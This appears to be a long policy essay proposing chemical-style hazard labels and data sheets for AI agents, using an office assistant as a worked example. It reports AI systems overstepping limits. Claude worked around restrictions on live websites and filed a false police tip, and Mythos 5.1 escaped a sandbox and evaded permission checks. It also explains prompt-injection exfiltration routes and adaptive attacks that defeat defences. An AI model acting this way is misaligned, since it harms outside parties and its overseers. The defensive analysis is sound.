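The office assistant fails this rule. It would still fail without its email tool, because a request for a web page can also carry data out. It would pass if the firm removed web browsing and limited the assistant to reading documents written by the firm's own staff, even if the assistant could still email anyone.

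A single tool can have all three properties. Willison's example is a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub that could read comments from the public, open private code and publish changes. This connector would look simpler on an ingredient list than ten harmless tools.

Some people at Anthropic think that better models and filters have made the rule less necessary. In a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models in a coding agent with "auto mode", which checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous (Willison, 2026, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*). An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

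Willison replied that he wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could recognise a harmful outside program that looked like a normal part of the job. If the 720 attempts were independent, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 3/720, or about 0.4%. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it could plausibly be as high as about 4%, because there were only 72 scenarios.

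A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks can still do badly against people who adapt. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, kept adjusting their attacks on 12 published defences. The original attack success rates reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study predates the models in Anthropic's test, so it doesn't refute that result, but anyone classifying these systems should want a similar test before giving up Willison's rule.

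### Meta's Rule of Two

Willison's rule covers only stolen data. If a hostile document leads an assistant to delete the firm's accounts, nothing has left the building. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the properties to include such cases. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
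- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state (such as by deleting a file) or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions or another reliable check.

The rule has a precedent in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser. Since 2019, Chromium's developers have allowed code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privileges (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*).

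Meta's example of a system that fails is an email assistant that reads messages from anyone (A), has access to the whole inbox (B) and can send replies (C). A travel assistant passes with A and B if it asks the user to confirm each booking and opens only web addresses from trusted sources. A coding agent passes with B and C if it can change the company's systems but reads only material from trusted authors.

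The two rules give different results for some versions of the office assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Willison's rule | Meta's rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read company files and the open web, email anyone | Fails | Fails | A stranger obtains the client list |
| Read company files and strangers' documents, delete files, send nothing out | Passes | Fails | A stranger's document causes it to delete files |
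| Read only files written by staff, email anyone | Passes | Passes | It emails the wrong person by mistake |
| Read the open web and fill in online forms, with no private data | Passes | Passes | It submits a false report |

Meta's original diagram labelled the combination in the last row (A and C) safe. Willison objected that untrusted text and the ability to change things can do harm together even without private data. One of the rule's authors agreed, and said the rule was meant as a minimum defence against the worst effects of prompt injection. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Other critics pointed out that many of the most useful agents need all three properties. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit to the rule, especially background work where asking for approval would be disruptive.

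Relying on human approval also weakens the classification, because it lets an agent with all three properties pass. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers were each asked to approve or refuse one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic has an interest in a result that favours its own product, but the low refusal rate is still another reason to leave an email approval rule out of the office assistant's classification.

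### Following data from one tool to the next

Willison's and Meta's rules are based on what an agent could do, not on where a particular piece of data goes. A more precise method, often called taint tracking, labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it. Anything the system produces from that data inherits the labels. Under a simple version of the rule, private data may go only to people allowed to see it, and untrusted text may not determine which action the system takes.

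In the office assistant's original task, the contract price is confidential, but the printing company signed the contract, so the assistant may email the price to that company. The price list comes from the web, so the assistant may take a number from it but not a new recipient. The software allows the task, although the assistant has all three of Willison's properties. If text on the web page caused the assistant to attach the client list or write to a different address, the software would block the email.

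Tracking also catches hazards that develop across sessions, which Meta's rule can miss. One session might save a stranger's text to a shared folder, and a later session with access to the client list might read it as an ordinary company file. Each session could appear to have only two of the properties. A label that stayed with the file would show the connection between them.

One drawback is that the labels spread. If a report draws on 40 internal files and one web page, the whole report becomes both private and untrusted, and the assistant can do very little with it. Some developers have suggested graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels, or letting a person clear a document after reading it. But the person would miss anything they can't see, such as text hidden on a page.

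Another drawback of taint tracking is the work it takes. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe several security methods, including Nvidia's version of taint tracking, as highly complex for developers without security training, and note that the controls depend heavily on human oversight. A classifier could get some of the benefit with less work by mapping where data could go, without tracking it while the assistant runs. The map would show that the client list can reach the email tool, but not how often it would.

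### Singapore's list of risks by capability

Khoo and Foo, of Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, offer an alternative called the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which lists risks by what a system can do. It covers 13 capabilities, such as running code, managing files, searching the internet and sending official communications without human oversight. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools because many search tools do the same thing and a single tool can have many uses. This partly solves the problem of listing "email" as an ingredient.

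Each risk in the framework has a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The source can be a capability, a component such as the model, or a design choice such as access controls. A company identifies its system's capabilities, looks up the risks, and scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. It drops the risks below its chosen thresholds and applies the recommended controls to the rest.

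| Hypothetical system | Capabilities | Applicable risks | Risks left after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 3 | 38 | 10 |
| Coding assistant for non-programmers | 7 | 48 | 25 |

The coding assistant has more risks left partly because its company chose a lower threshold for likelihood.

Khoo and colleagues address hazards from combinations mainly at the end, when a company has chosen its controls and considers the residual risks. They give "combinatorial risks which arise from the interaction of two or more capabilities" as an example, and acknowledge that residual risks are hard to identify because they depend so much on the particular system.

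Some joint hazards may affect the scores earlier. The framework treats hostile instructions on websites as a risk of internet search. For the research assistant, this risk scores 4 out of 5 for impact because manipulation could lead to many other harms. An assessor might raise the score to 5 if the system could also open a client list. But an assessor who considers one capability at a time might miss this, or might drop two minor risks that would be serious together.

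The 13 capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 sets of three, few enough that a central team could review all 364 once and publish a list of the dangerous ones. The combination of internet search, file management and official communication would be on the list, since together they can have all of Willison's properties. The list would also flag some harmless systems, such as one that can open only public files, but a firm could argue for an exception based on its system's actual permissions.

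European law doesn't provide such a list either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the law regulates the model and the system separately. A system's connections can affect its legal class. A customer-service agent, for example, becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit decisions. But the AI Act does not define "agent", and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their autonomous use of tools.

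Technical standards were still in draft, so although the model's provider had duties for the model and the agent's provider had duties for the system, neither had an official method for identifying new hazards that arise when the parts are combined. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would also contain most of the information a classifier needs to apply Willison's or Meta's rule.

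### Safe documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can create a hazard even when nobody has planted hostile instructions. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents. When documents were used, a search program found the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each question, and the model had to answer using only those. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe.

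Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. An obvious explanation would be that some of the paragraphs contained harmful information, but An and colleagues found this in only 5.3% of the sets. The table shows how often several of the models gave unsafe answers:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
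|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were rare, so more than four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the documents were safe. Sometimes a model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on an article about police trackers to give advice on evading the police. At other times it added harmful knowledge from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training hadn't prepared the models for summarising sources. Gemma's low figure for unsafe answers is less reassuring than it looks, because the model was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions.

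The experiment changed the instructions as well as adding documents, so the documents may not account for the whole increase. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes more carefully by testing five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, and random safe documents.

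All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer. With documents that were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen-2.5 clearly less safe. Every model gave its safest answers with random documents, often because it replied that the documents did not contain the information. A longer input alone therefore did not make the models unsafe.

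Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight models real web pages related to harmful requests. Even pages that argued or warned against the harmful act increased compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. Compliance was also higher when the model fetched a page with a tool than when the page was already in its input. The average scores were 2.66 and 2.47 on a scale from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), though only five of the eight models showed this difference.

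*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that larger Gemma models were generally safer, but that models of every size from 1 billion to 27 billion weights became less safe when they became agents.

These findings are the kind of "available information" that a classifier must consider under the chemical rule. The effect varies too much between models for a fixed adjustment, so a firm that adds retrieval should repeat its tests with harmful questions, using relevant documents. Testing with random documents would make the system look safer than it is. Combining models creates a similar problem, as researchers showed in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that are individually safe.

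### When a safeguard justifies a milder class

Safeguards are the antagonists in an AI system, because developers add them to reduce the harm from the other parts. In June 2026, Anthropic released two products with the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's safeguards pass queries on certain topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The topics include hacking, biology and chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos has some of these safeguards lifted.

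Classifying each product separately would show a real difference between the products that a single class for the underlying model would hide, but Fable's milder class would then depend on its safeguards. Under an OSHA rule that fits this case, a supplier need not classify a chemical if conclusive experiments show that it is not biologically available, which in practice means that the body can't take it up. Similarly, Fable's hacking ability is still in the weights, but the safeguards are supposed to keep users from reaching it.

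Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. If the harm comes from careless users, the filter reduces it to about a hundredth, which could well justify a milder category. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A supplier can reduce this chance by banning accounts after repeated attempts, but an attacker who finds one method that works can probably use it again. For this reason, Willison considers 99% a failing grade in application security.

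Stricter filters can also catch harmless requests. Anthropic expected this when it tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively. At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Someone classifying the system's hazards can't use that figure to judge protection, because it doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

The protection also depends on which model answers the requests that the filter catches. At launch, that model was Opus 4.8, which Axios reported lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic later named Opus 5 as the replacement in a description of its biology safeguards. Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable, but presumably more capable than Opus 4.8. If so, the same filter could catch the same requests and still provide less protection. The product's list of ingredients should therefore include the replacement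 model, and the product should be tested again whenever that model changes.

Limits enforced by ordinary software are easier to trust than filters that have to recognise harmful text. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, restricts the network requests that ChatGPT can use to send data out. Hostile instructions can still reach the model, but the mode is meant to stop stolen data from leaving. Such limits can have gaps. Willison reports that in July 2026 a researcher got past Claude's restrictions on which web pages it could open and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap by tightening the restriction, whereas a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests may have no single fault to fix.

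Fable could therefore have a milder class than Mythos for accidents and careless misuse if ordinary tests supported it. Before Fable gets a milder class for weapons and serious cyberattacks, Anthropic should have to show that skilled attackers failed even after adapting to the safeguards. The class should also name the safeguards it relies on and lapse if Anthropic removes them, which Mythos shows it can do, although customers can't. The underlying model would keep its more severe class in either case, because anyone who stole the weights would get them without the filter.

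### What live access adds

A system can also do harm without an attacker or private data. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

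In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but no one detected and reported what had happened for two months, which the police called unacceptable.

The false tip became a message to the police because the connection was live, whereas on a copy of the website it would have been only a mistake in a test. Under the substitution test, the hazard would belong to the combination if either a more careful model or a disconnected form would have prevented it. Willison's rule and Meta's might both have missed the problem, since a browsing agent without private data passes both.

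A safeguard such as an instruction not to submit forms shouldn't lower a system's hazard class if the model may find another way to submit them.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That protects other people's websites, but an evaluator who tests only on copies of websites may miss problems that appear on the real ones. One compromise is to let the system read live pages through software that blocks anything it tries to submit. The evaluator would count every blocked submission as if it had gone through, so that the blocking didn't make the product look safer than it is.

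## A worked classification of one AI agent, with its label

Suppose the firm has to label its office assistant before employees can use it. The model runs on a supplier's servers, behind a filter that the firm can't switch off. The firm's scaffold lets the model open web pages, retrieve documents, run code and send email, and employees must approve each email. Nobody has tested this combination. A dagger (†) marks every invented figure and every result calculated from one.

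The firm classifies the system as it is deployed, including the supplier's filter but not the approval rule, which only limits exposure. This example covers two hazards, though a full scheme would cover many.

| Hazard | A system is in Category 1 if it can |
|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | solve at least 50%† of a fixed set of tasks in exploiting software flaws |
| Leaking private data | read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out |

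A real scheme would need a reason to draw the first line at 50%, such as evidence that attackers gain little from systems that score lower. The second line is Willison's rule, which depends on the system's properties and needs no score.

### Help with cyberattacks

The firm has no test results for the whole system, so it looks for results from a similar one. The supplier has tested its own coding agent, which uses the same model in a different scaffold with different tools. The rule for substantially similar mixtures allows only one part to be replaced, and the replacement must not affect the other parts. Here the scaffold and the tools both differ, and a scaffold can change what a model does, so the firm can't use the supplier's result.

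The remaining option is to classify the agent from its ingredients. The model alone solves 30%† of the tasks. When the developer measures each tool separately, code execution adds 8† percentage points and retrieval adds 6†. The sum is 44%†, which is below the threshold.

Multiplying failure rates gives nearly the same answer. The model fails on 70%† of the tasks alone, 62%† with code execution and 64%† with retrieval. If the two tools' effects are independent, the assistant with both should fail on 70 × (62/70) × (64/70), or about 57%†, and succeed on 43%†.

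Neither calculation includes the firm's scaffold. The largest scaffold gap that Starace found was 28 points, and adding it raises the estimate from 44% to 72%†. The cutoff between categories lies between those two figures, so the calculation can't determine the agent's class.

The 28 points come from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the GAIA benchmark. They may not apply to exploiting software flaws at all, and only illustrate how uncertain the estimate is. Starace's smaller gaps on the harder GAIA tasks wouldn't show whether the 28 points apply to exploiting software flaws.

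| Allowance for the scaffold | Where it comes from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 44%† |
| 6 points | GPT-5.5 | 50%† |
| 14 points | Opus 4.7, counting interrupted runs as failures | 58%† |
| 17 points | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61%† |
| 28 points | Opus 4.7, leaving out interrupted runs | 72%† |

The scaffold could also lower the score. If the developer measured the two tools in an excellent scaffold and the firm's is poor, the same 28 points would bring the estimate down to 16%†. The tools may also affect each other. Retrieval might find a published description of a flaw, and code execution would let the model test it, so together they could add more than 14† points. The filter lowers the score by an unknown amount.

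The safety margin in the EU's code of practice has to allow for tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The firm could likewise add 28 points to every estimate and label any system that then reaches the line. But with these two tools, any model that scored 8%† or more by itself would be in Category 1, and a label that covers so many systems wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

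Only a test of the complete assistant would settle the class. The testers should use the same tasks as for the bare model, because the category line refers to those tasks. They should also use the model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and filter that employees will get, and record the number of attempts and the computing time they allow. The targets should be copies on an isolated network, so that a successful attack harms nobody. When the filter blocks a request, the testers should reword it and try again, as an attacker would.

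With 300† tasks, the firm could be confident that the assistant belongs below the line only if it scored 45% or less. An assistant with a true success rate of 50% would score that low only about one time in twenty. Suppose the assistant solves 171† of the 300†, or 57%†. The plausible range for its true success rate is then about 51% to 63%†, so it is in Category 1 and the firm no longer needs the 44% or the 72%.

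### Leaking private data

The firm can classify this hazard from the assistant's settings alone. They give the assistant all three properties in Willison's rule, so it is in Category 1. Similarly, ECHA says that a mixture of a flammable substance and an oxidising one may be explosive.

A clean run of 300† ordinary tasks shouldn't cancel this class, because ordinary tasks contain no hostile instructions.

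The firm decides to remove outside communication instead. Disconnecting the email tool isn't enough, because web requests can also carry data out, and the assistant's code can open a network connection. If the chat window loads images automatically, the model can produce an image address that contains the data. The firm therefore makes these changes:

- It removes the email tool, and employees copy the assistant's text into their own emails.
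- It removes web browsing. A separate program copies suppliers' price lists into a folder every night.
- It runs the assistant's code on a machine without network access.
- It limits the chat window to plain text.

This second version can still do its original job of comparing the contract with the price list and writing to the printing company. It still reads private data and text from outsiders, but it can't send anything out, so it is no longer in Category 1 for leaking private data.

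That result holds only if the model can't get around the restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Through monitoring, it also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs, which could still be nearly 100 in a million. The firm should therefore block network access with separate equipment that the assistant's code can't reach.

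Client names could still leak by one narrow route. The printing company could hide an instruction in its price list, the assistant could follow it and include client names in its letter to that company, and the employee could send the letter without noticing. The attacker would have to be a supplier the employee was already writing to. Under the rule, this counts as a human mistake, but the firm should warn its staff about it.

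If the assistant's code can alter company files, the second version still fails Meta's Rule of Two, and a full scheme would need another hazard class for damaged files. Giving the code read-only access to those files would remove that hazard.

The hacking class also stays for now. The new version may solve fewer than the 57%† of tasks the old one solved, because it can no longer browse the web. But it can still run code, and the firm has no test that shows a lower score. Keeping the old class can't understate the hazard, because Category 1 is the most severe.

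### The label and the data sheet

An American chemical label names the product and carries a signal word ("Danger" or "Warning"), hazard statements, symbols and precautions. If a chemical is acutely toxic by more than one route, OSHA requires the signal word for the most severe category but all the relevant hazard statements. The label for the second version of the assistant could look like this:

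| Part of the label | Text |
|---|---|
| Product | Office assistant, version 2 |
| Signal word | Danger |
| Hazard statement | Can help a user break into computer systems (Category 1) |
| Precautions | Do not connect to email, the web or any other outside network. Give access only to named employees. |
| Unknown | The model that answers requests caught by the supplier's filter |

The data sheet gives the evidence behind the label. OSHA's *Safety Data Sheets (Mandatory)* sets out 16 sections for chemicals, four of which are optional. A supplier that finds no information for a heading must state that on the sheet. If the supplier has no data on a chemical and uses data on related ones, it must explain how it derived the result. The same rule would suit AI systems, because a reader needs to know which results come from tests of the actual product.

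| Heading | Entry for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Parts | Exact versions of the model and scaffold; code execution without network access; read-only access to company files and copied price lists; the supplier's filter |
| What the firm tested | Version 1 solved 171 of 300 hacking tasks (57%)† with web access and the filter on. Version 2 failed to send data out by email, web request, code or image address in 40† attempts. |
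| What the firm inferred | Hacking, Category 1: from version 1, because removing a tool does not lower a class without a new test. Data leaks, no class: from the settings, by Willison's rule. |
| What is unknown | The replacement model behind the filter; any hidden triggers from the model's training |
| What must not be connected | Any tool that can send data out, including email, web browsing, code with network access and a chat window that loads images |
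| Known limitation | A hostile price list could influence the text that an employee sends to that supplier |
| What requires a new classification | A new model, scaffold, tool or filter; wider permissions; more computing time per task; a confirmed leak or a newly published attack |

The 40† attempts test whether the restrictions work, but they are too few to rule out a rare failure, so the class is based on the settings.

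A chemical supplier would state what percentage of a mixture is unknown. The firm can't do that for the assistant, so its sheet names each unknown part. This is arguably more useful, because a hidden trigger in the model matters more than an unknown calculator.

The list of forbidden connections corresponds to the "incompatible materials" on a chemical data sheet. It matters more here, because adding an email tool would put the second version in Category 1 for data leaks, and whoever maintains the assistant in two years may not know why it doesn't have one.

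### When the firm has to classify again

*Article 15* on reachonline.eu requires European chemical suppliers to re-examine a hazardous mixture's class when they change its recipe significantly. They must do this if the amount of a hazardous ingredient changes beyond fixed limits. An ingredient that makes up 2% of the mixture can vary by 30% of that amount, from 1.4% to 2.6%, while one that makes up half can vary by only 5%, from 47.5% to 52.5%. Suppliers must also re-examine the class if they add or replace an ingredient at or above its cut-off value. They have to look out for new scientific information and reclassify the mixture if the information is reliable and might affect the result. They can skip the re-examination if they have a valid scientific reason to expect no change of class.

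Most of this also applies to the office assistant. A new model or tool counts as a new ingredient, and a newly published attack counts as new information. If the same software moved to another server and the checksums matched, that would be a good reason not to repeat the evaluation.

The limits on amounts are harder to copy. More computing time per task can make an assistant better at hacking, but nobody knows what increase is small enough to ignore. The firm could repeat its 300† tasks after every increase, or set a maximum and test the assistant at that level.

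An AI scheme should also be broader than the European rule on recipes, which applies only to mixtures that the supplier has already classified as hazardous. The second version of the assistant has no class for data leaks, but systems like it need a new classification when somebody adds a tool.

The EU's code of practice has a similar trigger. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the model's provider must repeat its full assessment of systemic risk if the model's use or its integration into AI systems changes substantially. But the firm, not the provider, knows that it has connected an email account.

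New models may create most of the reclassification work. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced the next version on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A firm that adopted each version on release would have had to classify its assistant twice in ten weeks.

### What model providers must tell the firm

A company that buys an acid receives enough information to classify a product made from it. The data sheet gives a unique identifier for the chemical, such as a CAS number, along with measures of toxicity such as the ATE and any relevant, readily available information on interactions. If the purchased product is a mixture, the sheet gives the concentration of each ingredient that counts as a health hazard. A supplier can keep an identity or an exact concentration secret, but OSHA requires it to say so on the sheet.

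In Europe, suppliers must provide the sheet free of charge, no later than the first delivery. According to reachonline.eu's *Article 31*, they must update it without delay when they learn of a new hazard, and send the dated revision to everyone they supplied in the past 12 months.

The AI Act also requires model providers to inform the companies that build on their models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the information must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The required minimum gives a classifier much less. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists items such as the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the formats it accepts and the origin of its training data, but no test results.

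Article 53 requires providers to document their evaluation results for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can ask to see them. The firm has to build a safe assistant but has no corresponding right to see the results.

The code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form* that shows which items go to these downstream firms and which only to authorities.

| What a classifier needs | Chemical data sheet | What the form gives a downstream firm |
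|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | CAS number or other unique identifier | Model name and version; proof of authenticity, such as a checksum, goes only to authorities |
| Potency | Measures such as the ATE | No field |
| Amount | Concentration or a range | The range in which the model's size falls, which does not measure hazard |
| Interactions | Relevant information that is readily available | No field |
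| Dangerous combinations | Incompatible materials | Kinds of system that the model can or should not be part of |

The last row comes closest to a chemical warning. A provider could use it to state that the model should not control a system that reads both private files and strangers' web pages. But the form lets the provider list either suitable or unsuitable systems, so a provider can fill in the field with "conversational assistants and decision support" and give no warning.

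The firm can ask the model's provider for more information. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires providers that have signed the code to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the firm needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system. The firm could reasonably ask for the model's hacking score with code execution switched on, but the provider might refuse, citing confidentiality, or might never have run that test.

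Providers must also keep the documentation current and store old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter doesn't expressly require them to send revisions to existing customers, which chemical suppliers must do. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that uses an open-source model can at least test the weights itself.

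### System cards and hazard numbers

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often contain much more of what a classifier needs. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages and includes four tests of hacking ability. Like the earlier Fable and Mythos, the two products differ only in their safeguards, and the card states which one Anthropic used for each test. The firm's data sheet would record this too, because results for Mythos 5.1 are closer to the model's underlying ability, while results for Fable 5.1 describe the product that most customers can buy.

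Anthropic also tested the model's resistance to prompt injection when it writes code, operates a computer and uses a web browser. The office assistant does some of the same work, so the results are relevant, but Anthropic couldn't have tested the firm's own scaffold and permissions.

Some developers revise their system cards after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, much like the revision history of a chemical data sheet. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A firm that read only the first version might have relied too heavily on the clean results.

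It is harder to find what has changed from one model to the next. Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) reviews so many of these cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each. A small firm would benefit if the card itself showed what was new, for example in a one-page list of the test results that had changed since the last version.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic format. The authors, who work at the software company Red Hat, complain that most cards describe the model and leave out the rest of the system. They point out that the risk from an assistant with retrieval often depends more on who can open which documents than on the base model.

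The proposed "Hazard-Aware System Card" would list the system's parts, its known hazards, the safeguard for each hazard and the changes in each version. Each hazard would get a number. In a hypothetical example, users of a health chatbot obtain dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer records this hazard as ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a safeguard, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes version 1.3 of the card. Software could also read the card, so a company could automatically block any product with an unresolved hazard.

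Such numbers would help the firm check whether its supplier had fixed a particular problem. But no central body assigns them, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit that developers who issue their own could create overlapping numbers. Unlike CAS numbers, which identify ingredients, these numbers identify hazards, so the firm would still have no standard way to record that its email tool can only save drafts.

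The proposed card includes the probability of each hazard for a given input. For a hazard such as hacking, the firm would also need to know how capable the system is and under what conditions the developer measured that capability.

### Where the firm would get stuck

The firm could classify the data leak without much help from the supplier, because it can read most of the relevant settings itself. It would get stuck on the hacking class, because the calculation requires the model's score on the test that defines the category, and neither the AI Act's minimum list nor the code's form requires the provider to supply that score. A system card may include hacking scores, but they come from tests the developer chose, so the firm may not be able to compare them with the category's threshold.

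Even with the right score, the firm would need to know which scaffold and tools the developer used, how many attempts it allowed and whether the filter was on. The developer may never have measured the gains of 8† and 6† points, because it has little reason to test each tool separately on a hacking test. The firm would also need the range of scores across several scaffolds on the same test, to replace the 28 points borrowed from GAIA.

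The most useful addition to the *Model Documentation Form* would therefore be a field for hazard test results and the conditions of each test. Without it, a ten-person firm has to pay for the whole-system test to find out whether its assistant needs a label.
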